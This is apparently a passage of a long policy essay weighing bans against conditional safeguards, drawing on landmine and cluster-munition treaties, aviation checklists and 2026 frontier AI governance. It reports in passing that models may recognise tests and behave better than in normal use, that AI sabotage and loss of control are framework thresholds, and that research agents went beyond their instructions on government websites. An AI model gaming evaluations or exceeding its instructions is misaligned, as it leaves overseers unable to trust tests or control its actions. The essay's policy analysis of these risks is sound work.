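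These conditions have to cover more than a model's release. Staff may use a model for months before customers can, thieves could steal it, and a model with access to other computers could do damage during a test.

### How Anthropic's framework works

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is voluntary and works in five steps. It is separate from the limits on military use that the company put in its Pentagon contract.

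1. Anthropic names four dangerous capabilities and describes a threshold for each.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to have at each threshold, and the stronger ones it thinks every developer should have.
3. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones. The report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.
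4. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. If their case relies heavily on the risks that rivals would create anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.
5. An outside reviewer must see the nearly unredacted report and comment publicly if it covers a model past the fourth threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

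| Threshold | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filters, access controls and constant testing for ways around them | A strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model makes catastrophe much more likely |
| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | The same protections for more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers | Protections that even well-funded teams could not reliably defeat |
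| AI could sabotage important work it has access to | Reports on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor them | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research, including on AI itself | Logs of all critical AI development, checks on the models' behaviour, and ambitious security projects | A strong argument covering outside attackers, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

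The fourth threshold has mattered most in 2026. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubled speed means two years' progress in one. If developers normally make a ninefold gain in a year by tripling both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms, at double speed they would make an 81-fold gain in a year.

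Passing a threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon catch up, or if every competitor with a similar model has shown that its safeguards are strong and Anthropic's are weaker. In a close race against careless rivals, which may be the most dangerous case, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

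Anthropic's original policy was much closer to an enforceable condition. The company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old text, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

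Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research and influence the rest. Poland and the Baltic states gave a similar reason for leaving the mine ban, which did not restrict Russia.

The argument has some force, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the policy says that the situation Anthropic fears has not yet arisen. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, one critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

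Anthropic also made smaller changes as its models approached the thresholds. In May 2025 it narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. In July 2026 it revised the research threshold to exclude cases where AI was speeding up research but something else was slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed constant.

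Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes. It thought the main danger at ASL-3 came from many users getting around the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. Thresholds written before anyone has built the models are also bound to need correction. But a company that can rewrite a condition just before it applies has much more freedom than an army bound by Amended Protocol II. Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company publishes a log of them, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

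### Whether companies did what they promised

Some of the evidence is good. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. But the company judged this itself, by comparing an automated system with several months of outsiders' findings.

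Its August risk report disclosed a worse result. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that the company had found an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological requests. Anthropic had promised to maintain these filters. Nobody seems to have decided to break the promise, just as armies rarely decided to let a minefield fence fall down. The disclosure counts in the company's favour, since outsiders would probably not have found the gap.

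Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows why some safeguards are difficult to check. Much of its argument about sabotage depends on testing how models behave, and it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Tests of submunitions don't have this problem, although a submunition may perform differently in mud than on a test range.

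The report's most contested claim concerned the speed of AI research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe that research was moving twice as fast. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had already criticised the previous report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) said that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

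In November 2026 METR, which had access to internal data, concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers.

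On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model alone did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the threshold covers expected acceleration as well as what current models have done.

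Anthropic then paused general releases of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. But acceleration comes from models that a company uses internally, and pausing releases does not by itself stop that use.

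Other companies have published basic safety documents late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a safety report in August. A late report is of little use as a condition on release, because users already have the model.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped work on its strongest models twice, which is the best evidence that companies will make real sacrifices. In August 2026 it postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the delay to a security incident involving Hugging Face, an AI startup, during a test of OpenAI's models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical",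 the highest level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened network access and permissions in its research systems. OpenAI also began to rewrite its framework, so the rules for the top threshold were changing just as a model approached it. The company described the old rules as outdated, which may well be true, but outsiders could not know in advance whether the new ones would be stricter.

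The second pause, in late September, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research model had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company was also reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found information that was already public and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

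Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. A framework is supposed to have safeguards ready beforehand, and August's tighter controls did not prevent September's problem. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this criticism. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, as a goal not yet reached.

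### American controls in 2026

The US government moved towards controls on AI releases in 2026 without adopting a clear rule. In May the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the plan a recognition that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

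An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order did not create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

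The withdrawal shows that a government can take a model off the market within days under laws it already has. It is less clear what a company must do to avoid this. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. The same difficulty arose with American cluster munitions in Lebanon, where the public could see the damage but the conditions were secret.

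Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". A few days earlier, after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

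Some company promises now have legal counterparts. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union all drew on company frameworks when they wrote rules for frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The main proposal for a ban is a short statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The text is in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

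Tens of thousands of people signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent of respondents agreed and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

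The proposed ban resembles a moratorium because it could be lifted. It differs from a conditional safeguard because no company could meet the conditions for lifting it through its own precautions. Lifting it would require scientific consensus and public support, but the statement does not explain how anyone would measure either.

The best argument for prohibiting superintelligence is that a failure might be impossible to correct. States could examine what mines had done and then change the rules, but they might not get a second attempt if a superintelligent system escaped human control. The average compliance rate would then matter less than the worst case. If six companies each had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping every vital safeguard working for a year, the chance of all six succeeding would be only 74 per cent. Most lapses would probably do no lasting harm, but a single one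 might cause an irreversible loss of control.

Another argument concerns fairness. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, argues that without a global consensus, everyone would bear the risks of superintelligence but not everyone would benefit. A company that decides the benefits justify the risks is making that trade-off for people who never agreed to it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a wider campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Candidates include controlling nuclear launches and copying itself without permission. Supporters generally want each red line to be clear enough to check, acceptable to every country, and aimed at harm that almost everyone thinks intolerable. Evaluators can look for unauthorised self-copying, so a ban on it meets the first condition fairly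 well, but a ban on superintelligence would be harder to check.

### Defining something that does not yet exist

The statement's background text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is flawed as a legal definition because a regulator could confirm that a system met it only after somebody had built the system. Models also improve unevenly, so a company could point to a few tasks that people still do better to argue that its system does not qualify.

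*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft includes a presumption that developers who exceed the treaty's limits without permission from an international agency are trying to build superintelligence.

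The negotiators of the cluster munitions ban made a similar choice when they rejected a limit based on the dud rate and counted submunitions instead. An inspector could measure the computing power used in training, but a fixed limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example, the same amount of computing would achieve 243 times as much after five years. The agency would have to keep lowering the limit, and the limit would stop some harmless research.

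Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that company conditions also rely on thresholds that are hard to measure. Anthropic admits that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and OpenAI is still looking for a common measure. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Any measure good enough to trigger a safeguard should also work for a ban.

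The term "superintelligence" is becoming less useful. In September the White House ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). An American law banning superintelligence would now need to define the term to exclude chatbots.

### Who would check, and what a ban would cost

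An international agency would need access to large data centres in every country that could build such systems, including the United States and China, neither of which has offered it. Inspectors could count computers more easily than judge a 186-page risk report, but they would also have to look for secret sites and for research that made smaller data centres sufficient. A ban would be most dangerous if careful developers obeyed it while others continued in secret.

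Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that it could bring great benefits in medicine, science and the fight against poverty, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, and limits on the speed of development to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

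His first objection is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against the international prohibition that most supporters want. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because restraint works only if competitors share it. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The companies and the campaigners therefore agree that somebody other than a single company should be able to halt development, but they disagree about whether to halt it now or only when a model fails a test.

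The Future of Life Institute replies that AI tools could still advance medicine and science under a prohibition. This is true of existing tools, but the same general abilities make a model useful to a biologist and bring it closer to superintelligence, so a limit strict enough to be safe would probably delay some treatments that would have extended people's lives. If Amodei is right that developers can make the risks very small, this delay is hard to justify. But his own company would judge whether the risks were that small, and its August report had already underestimated how fast its research was accelerating.

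## When a ban does better than a safeguard

Nobody has published a compliance rate for any of the conditions on use in the table below, so any comparison of bans with safeguards must rely on rougher evidence.

| Case | Condition | Who had to carry it out | Could outsiders check? | What happened | What a ban did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying mines, from 1940 | Mark, map and clear minefields | Soldiers, often under fire | Rarely | Few armies did all three | None existed until 1997 |
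| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Fence the mines or make them self-destruct (the rules of 1996) | Soldiers and makers | No inspections | Untested when states chose a ban | Members destroyed over 55 million mines and almost stopped laying them |
| Lebanon, 2006 | Fire cluster munitions only into open, unpopulated areas | Israeli commanders and gun crews | They saw the duds but not the orders | Units fired into residential areas | None existed |
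| Dud-rate limits | At most 1 per cent duds | Makers | Only by costly field surveys | About 10 per cent at the M85 sites measured | Members destroyed 179 million submunitions |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | No cluster munitions in cities or in Russia; keep records | Ukrainian forces | Partly | Apparent use in Russia; little known about the rest | Ukraine suspended the mine ban; five states left it |
| Facial recognition | Find other evidence before an arrest | Police officers | Seldom | Officers in 15 of 23 departments made arrests without it | Some officers evaded local bans |
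| AI targeting | A person checks each target | Military officers | No | Disputed reports of 20-second checks | None exists |
| Sexual images | Filters on image tools | Companies | Yes, by testing the tools | X added technical limits after 16 days | Too early to tell |
| Advanced AI models | Safeguards that match the danger | Developers | Partly | Some pauses, some weakened promises | None exists |

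Conditions on use have the worst record, especially where the person responsible was in a hurry and the person at risk could not see what was happening. Conditions on design did somewhat better, although American mines in Kuwait and the M85 failed far more often than their owners had claimed. Grok's image feature was unusual because anyone could see the results, which helps explain why X changed it so quickly.

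The evidence on bans is more limited. Only the two weapons treaties have a long, monitored record, and most of their members had little use for the weapons.

### A simple model

A ban prevents harm but also takes away whatever the technology was good for, so the comparison has to include benefits. For each use, let

- *B* be the benefit
- *r* be the harm if the user carries out the safeguard
- *H* be the harm if the user does not
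- *p* be the compliance rate
- *q* be the share of uses that continue under a ban, all without the safeguard.

If the law permits the technology, an average use is worth *B* − *pr* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Under a ban, the uses that stop bring neither benefit nor harm, and each one that continues is worth *B* − *H*. Averaged over all the original uses, that comes to *q*(*B* − *H*). Suppose *H* is greater than both *B* and *r*. Permission then does better than a ban when

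*p* > (1 − *q*)(*H* − *B*) / (*H* − *r*)

With *B* = 10, *r* = 2 and *H* = 50, a careful use brings a net gain of 8 and a careless one a net loss of 40, so each careless use cancels out five careful ones. If everyone obeys the ban, permission is better only when more than five in six users (83 per cent) carry out the safeguard. If a tenth of the uses continue despite the ban, the threshold falls to 75 per cent.

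These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If *B* were 30, a compliance rate of 42 per cent would be enough to beat a perfectly obeyed ban. If *B* were less than *r*, even careful use would do more harm than good, and no compliance rate would be high enough.

Under the formula, as long as *B* is greater than *r*, a ban can do better than permission only if it stops some of the people who would have skipped the safeguard. Suppose a ban stops everyone who would have carried out the safeguard and no one else. If 75 per cent of users are careful, permission produces an average net loss of 4 per use in the example, but the ban produces a loss of 10, because it removes the useful cases and leaves the harmful ones. Such a ban does worse than permission at any compliance rate above zero.

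A ban may sometimes work better than a safeguard. A commander who would not bother to fence a minefield cannot lay mines if his government has destroyed them all. He may also expect to get into more trouble for laying a forbidden mine than for failing to put up a fence. But a detective who ignores the rule on corroboration might be just as willing to ask a neighbouring force to run a forbidden search.

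### Where the averages mislead

In the model, users are equally careful whatever the danger. In practice, compliance may fall when the harm is greatest, as it did when armies laid mines under fire. Suppose four uses in five are routine, with *H* = 20 and a compliance rate of 95 per cent, while the fifth is dangerous, with *H* = 170 and a compliance rate of 40 per cent. The average *H* is still 50, and average compliance is 84 per cent, just above the threshold. But permission now produces an average net loss of about 13 per use, and nine-tenths of the harm comes from dangerous uses without the safeguard.

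A lawmaker who could tell the two kinds of use apart in advance would do best to ban the dangerous kind and permit the routine kind. In the example, this gives an average net gain of nearly 6, compared with zero under a complete ban. The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons follows this logic. But the user must also be able to tell the two kinds apart, and Israel's 2006 order left it unclear which kind covered use in evacuated villages.

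The model also leaves out what happens to stocks. An army allowed to use a weapon under conditions keeps a supply of it, and a later government, or a country that buys the weapon, may be less careful. Türkiye's old cluster shells are an example. A ban that makes members destroy their stocks prevents those later uses. If the ban also stigmatizes the weapon, *q* may fall over time, even in countries that never joined.

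Controlling supply can work without a ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how Japan largely gave up guns for 250 years without outlawing them. In 1607 its government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city. It later paid them salaries whether or not they made guns, and approved almost no orders except its own. Through the rest of that century and the next, production never exceeded a few hundred guns a year, in a country with half a million samurai.

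This eventually put Japan at a military disadvantage. When the American naval commander Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853 to force the country to open its trade, Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and fired shot about a tenth as heavy as his. When Finland and Poland left the mine ban, they feared a similar disadvantage.

### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

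In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered why the armies of the Second World War had not used poison gas against each other. Enemies could hardly negotiate during the war, so each side had to guess which limit the other would respect. "No gas" was easier to guess than a partial limit because it is "simple and unambiguous". The armies might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of those limits might have been fairer, but each would have raised questions about how much gas was allowed, where and in what circumstances.

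Schelling concluded that an unspoken limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives the two sides no obvious place to stop. Governments may also respect such a limit because they cannot be sure of finding another in time if it breaks.

Schelling later applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of extracts from that book, includes his question about how close to a village an army could drop a nuclear weapon. He expected a government that had accepted one special target, such as a bridge, to find a second almost as compelling. Israeli gunners had a similar difficulty in 2006, when the distance they had to keep from buildings changed repeatedly.

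Part of Schelling's argument does not apply to civilians. He thought armies refrained from using gas mainly because the enemy could reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth agree, and point out that Germany did use gas in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate. A farmer beside a minefield cannot retaliate, and neither can a man wrongly arrested by police. A simple rule still helps them because other people can recognise a breach, but only if someone is willing to punish it.

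### Clear rules and cheap enforcement

A rule can be clear without being a ban. Lawyers distinguish rules, which specify in advance what people may do, from standards, which leave a court to decide afterwards whether someone's conduct was acceptable. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, whereas standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily work out how it applies to them.

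Bans and safeguards can each be written as a rule or a standard. Among safeguards, "all feasible precautions" is a standard, while Detroit's provision that a photo line-up does not count as corroboration is a rule. The EU's ban on tools for making sexual images contains a standard, because someone has to decide whether a provider's safeguards were "reasonable and adequate". Kaplow's argument therefore supports precise drafting more than it supports bans.

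A better argument for bans is that they can make offenders easier to catch. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) compares a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays with a special tax on Sunday sales. The tax lets people who particularly want to buy on a Sunday do so by paying extra, but a shopkeeper can evade it by recording Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector must spend time investigating to detect this. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any neighbour who sees it open can complain.

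In their model, an enforcer gains *A* from convicting an offender. Proving any offence costs *c*, and finding out that someone has not paid the tax costs a further *K*. Enforcers pursue tax cheats only if *A* is greater than *c* + *K*, but will enforce a ban if *A* is greater than *c*. With *A* = 10, *c* = 6 and *K* = 7, they enforce the ban but don't collect the tax.

But the ban also stops worthwhile sales, so the tax is better wherever enforcers can afford to collect it. A government could try to strengthen enforcement by rewarding convictions more generously, but this would encourage enforcers to bring false cases.

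A conditional safeguard is like the tax in that someone has to investigate each use to learn whether the user met the condition. A newly laid mine is therefore enough to prove a breach of the Mine Ban Treaty but not of the 1996 rules, which allow mines under certain conditions.

Crude rules have weaknesses too. They give people a reason to look for ways around them. When Mexico's government restricted foreign borrowing by banks, the banks borrowed through elaborate swap contracts instead. Crude rules can also overwhelm the enforcers. In *Quantity Restrictions with Imperfect Enforcement in an Overused Commons*, Berg and Kim model an overused shared resource. They find that a stricter limit can make overuse worse, because each offender is less likely to be caught as the number of offenders grows, which tempts still more people to break the rule.

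If inspectors can investigate 100 offenders a year, each offender has a 50 per cent chance of being investigated when there are 200 offenders, but only a 10 per cent chance when there are 1,000. This would weaken a ban on something that millions of people do at home, such as editing photographs, far more than a ban on minefields.

### When arms control has worked

Scharre and Lamberth tested similar ideas against attempts to control weapons since ancient times. They argue that success depends on how much governments want a limit and whether they can keep it. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. To keep a limit, they need a clear line, armies able to avoid crossing it, a way to check whether others comply, and preferably few countries whose cooperation is essential. Legal status seems to matter little, since governments have broken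 binding treaties and kept informal understandings.

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans, such as those on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, have mostly held, while rules allowing a weapon against some targets but not others have tended to fail in wartime. Between the world wars, for example, governments tried to limit submarine attacks and the bombing of cities, but both limits failed in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth also call the original rules on mines and incendiary weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons a "miserable failure".

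This is useful evidence for simple bans, but the two groups of weapons differ in more than the wording of the rules. Submarines and bombers had great military value, while armies could easily do without exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether governments want a limit. They suggest that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have succeeded where partial limits failed, which seems optimistic given how valuable these weapons were.

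The crossbow shows that a ban's simplicity can achieve little on its own. Popes banned its use against Christians in 1097 and again in 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the 12th century. Complicated rules have worked under favourable conditions. American and Soviet nuclear treaties set detailed limits, but only two governments had to agree, and the limits applied to weapons held in peacetime.

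Scharre and Lamberth observe that the mine and cluster munition treaties both begin with a flat prohibition and put the difficult exceptions in the definitions. They think this helped to stigmatise the weapons while letting governments keep some that they valued. In 2022 they judged both bans largely successful but warned that Russia's neighbours might come to see mines differently, as several did in 2025.

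### Where AI differs from mines

Some safeguards should be easier to enforce for AI than for mines. Software can record who ran a search, what it returned and how long somebody looked at the result, whereas there may be no record of whether anyone fenced a minefield. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, logs reduce *K*, the cost of discovering a breach. If logs cut *K* from 7 to 2 in the example above, enforcers could afford to police the safeguard, and the case for a crude ban would weaken.

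This works only if someone outside the organisation reads the logs. Even then, a log may record that an officer had a file open for ten minutes but not whether he thought about it.

A supplier that runs the software itself can also withdraw or change it after delivery, which no supplier can do with rockets. But whoever controls the software centrally can also loosen a safeguard. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a government could update a weapon's software as soon as inspectors had left.

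A few companies develop most of the leading AI models, which helps regulators. Basu and Dixit (2017) argue that an industry with few firms is easier to regulate because officials have fewer places to inspect, while numerous small firms may be "Too Small to Regulate". A condition on the companies that make AI is therefore more promising than one on every police force that buys it.

Open-weight models remove much of this advantage. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw the copies or repair their safeguards. A ban after publication has the same problem, because a government has no stock to count and destroy. Either kind of rule therefore works best before release.

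Benefits may be larger too, but they vary greatly between uses. An app that undresses people without their consent has hardly any legitimate benefit, so no plausible compliance rate would justify permitting it. Facial recognition helps to solve some serious crimes, and a workable safeguard would preserve that benefit.

For superintelligence, the disagreement is mostly about the size of *B* and *H*. If *B* is 10, *r* is 2 and *H* is 10,000, permission needs a compliance rate of 99.9 per cent to beat a perfectly obeyed ban. Someone who expects enormous benefits and sets *B* at 5,000 would accept a rate of about 50 per cent. Both calculations assume that a safeguard would work if a company carried it out, and nobody knows whether it would.

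AI is also harder to define clearly than a mine. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to pledging in the 19th century to fight without industrial technology. They do think governments could ban particular military uses of AI. Bruun suggests that with autonomous weapons, states may for the first time be regulating how people make decisions, whereas earlier treaties regulated a technology. If so, a ban on attacks without human control would be as hard to check as a safeguard.

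Scharre and Lamberth propose restricting things that inspectors can see. If governments fear swarms of small drones that choose their own targets, they could prohibit all small armed drones, however the software works. Cold War treaties used the same approach when they limited whole classes of missile because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. A ban on all small armed drones would be much easier to enforce than a ban on only those that choose their own targets, but armies would also have to give up drones that a person pilots, and few would agree to that today.

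### The choice of cases

The nine cases are not a random sample. Mines and cluster munitions became famous because they injured civilians, and reporters look for wrongful arrests. A detective who checks a match properly and drops the suspect does not make the news. The cases can show how safeguards fail, but not how often they fail across all technologies.

*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) has the same limitation. It draws lessons for AI from eleven compliance failures in other industries, so it cannot show how many organisations complied. It separates failures of leadership from failures of procedure, where training and internal processes do not match the policy, and failures of performance, where staff or machines do not do what the process requires. The distinction is useful because a better-written policy will not help much if staff ignore the current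 one.

The evidence on bans has the opposite bias. Governments usually adopt a ban only when enough of them are willing to give something up, so the bans that exist are probably the ones with the best chance of working.

### Checklists in aviation

Airlines are the usual example of an industry where people follow procedures well. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman sat in the cockpit and noted every deviation from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight. The researchers estimated that crews deviated in well under 1 per cent of the opportunities, since one airline's checklists alone had 197 items and crews could get each item wrong in several ways.

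Very few safeguards in the nine cases can have come close to that. Even so, pilots caught or discussed only 18 per cent of these deviations. In a sample of about half the flights, 89 per cent of the deviations had no visible consequence beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Dismukes and Berman attribute this to overlapping protections. If any one of three independent checks can prevent an accident, and each works 80 per cent of the time, all three fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Under the minefield rules, by contrast, the farmer's safety depended on every step going right.

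Real checks are not fully independent, however. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that crews deliberately broke at least one procedure on 49 per cent of more than 20,000 observed airline flights. Crews with two or more such breaches made 7.5 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 2.1 for crews with none. Crews complied least when following the procedure would have been disruptive. They are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they did so in only 3 per cent of such cases. Most of the other flights landed without incident.

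Private business flights provide a measured compliance rate for a condition on use, which none of the nine cases has. In 2014 a business jet crashed in Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board, after the crew tried to take off with the flight controls locked. The manufacturer required a check that would have revealed the locked controls, but investigators found that the crew had not completed it before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs.

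The industry's American association, the NBAA, then examined flight recorder data from 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015. *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) found that crews had skipped all or part of the check on 17.66 per cent of them. The rate across business aviation may be higher, because only 1 per cent of operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those are probably among the more careful.

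Crews' behaviour changed little after the crash. The share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.8 to about 1.5 per cent, but the overall rate of missed or incomplete checks was still 17.58 per cent in the last three months of 2015. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) reports that the crash investigators attribute skipped checks to procedural drift, in which crews who repeat a check many times without its ever seeming to matter may decide that it is unimportant and stop doing it. An officer who reviews an AI system's suggestions is in much the same position if the system is usually right.

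Pilots skipped this check although it was quick and their own lives depended on it. Detectives and targeting officers have less reason to be careful than pilots, because a wrong match could send someone else to jail and the officer is rarely in the building he approves for attack. Organisations that deploy AI could copy aviation's recorders and overlapping checks. But because the harm falls on other people, an outside body would also have to read the records and penalise anyone who skipped the safeguard.
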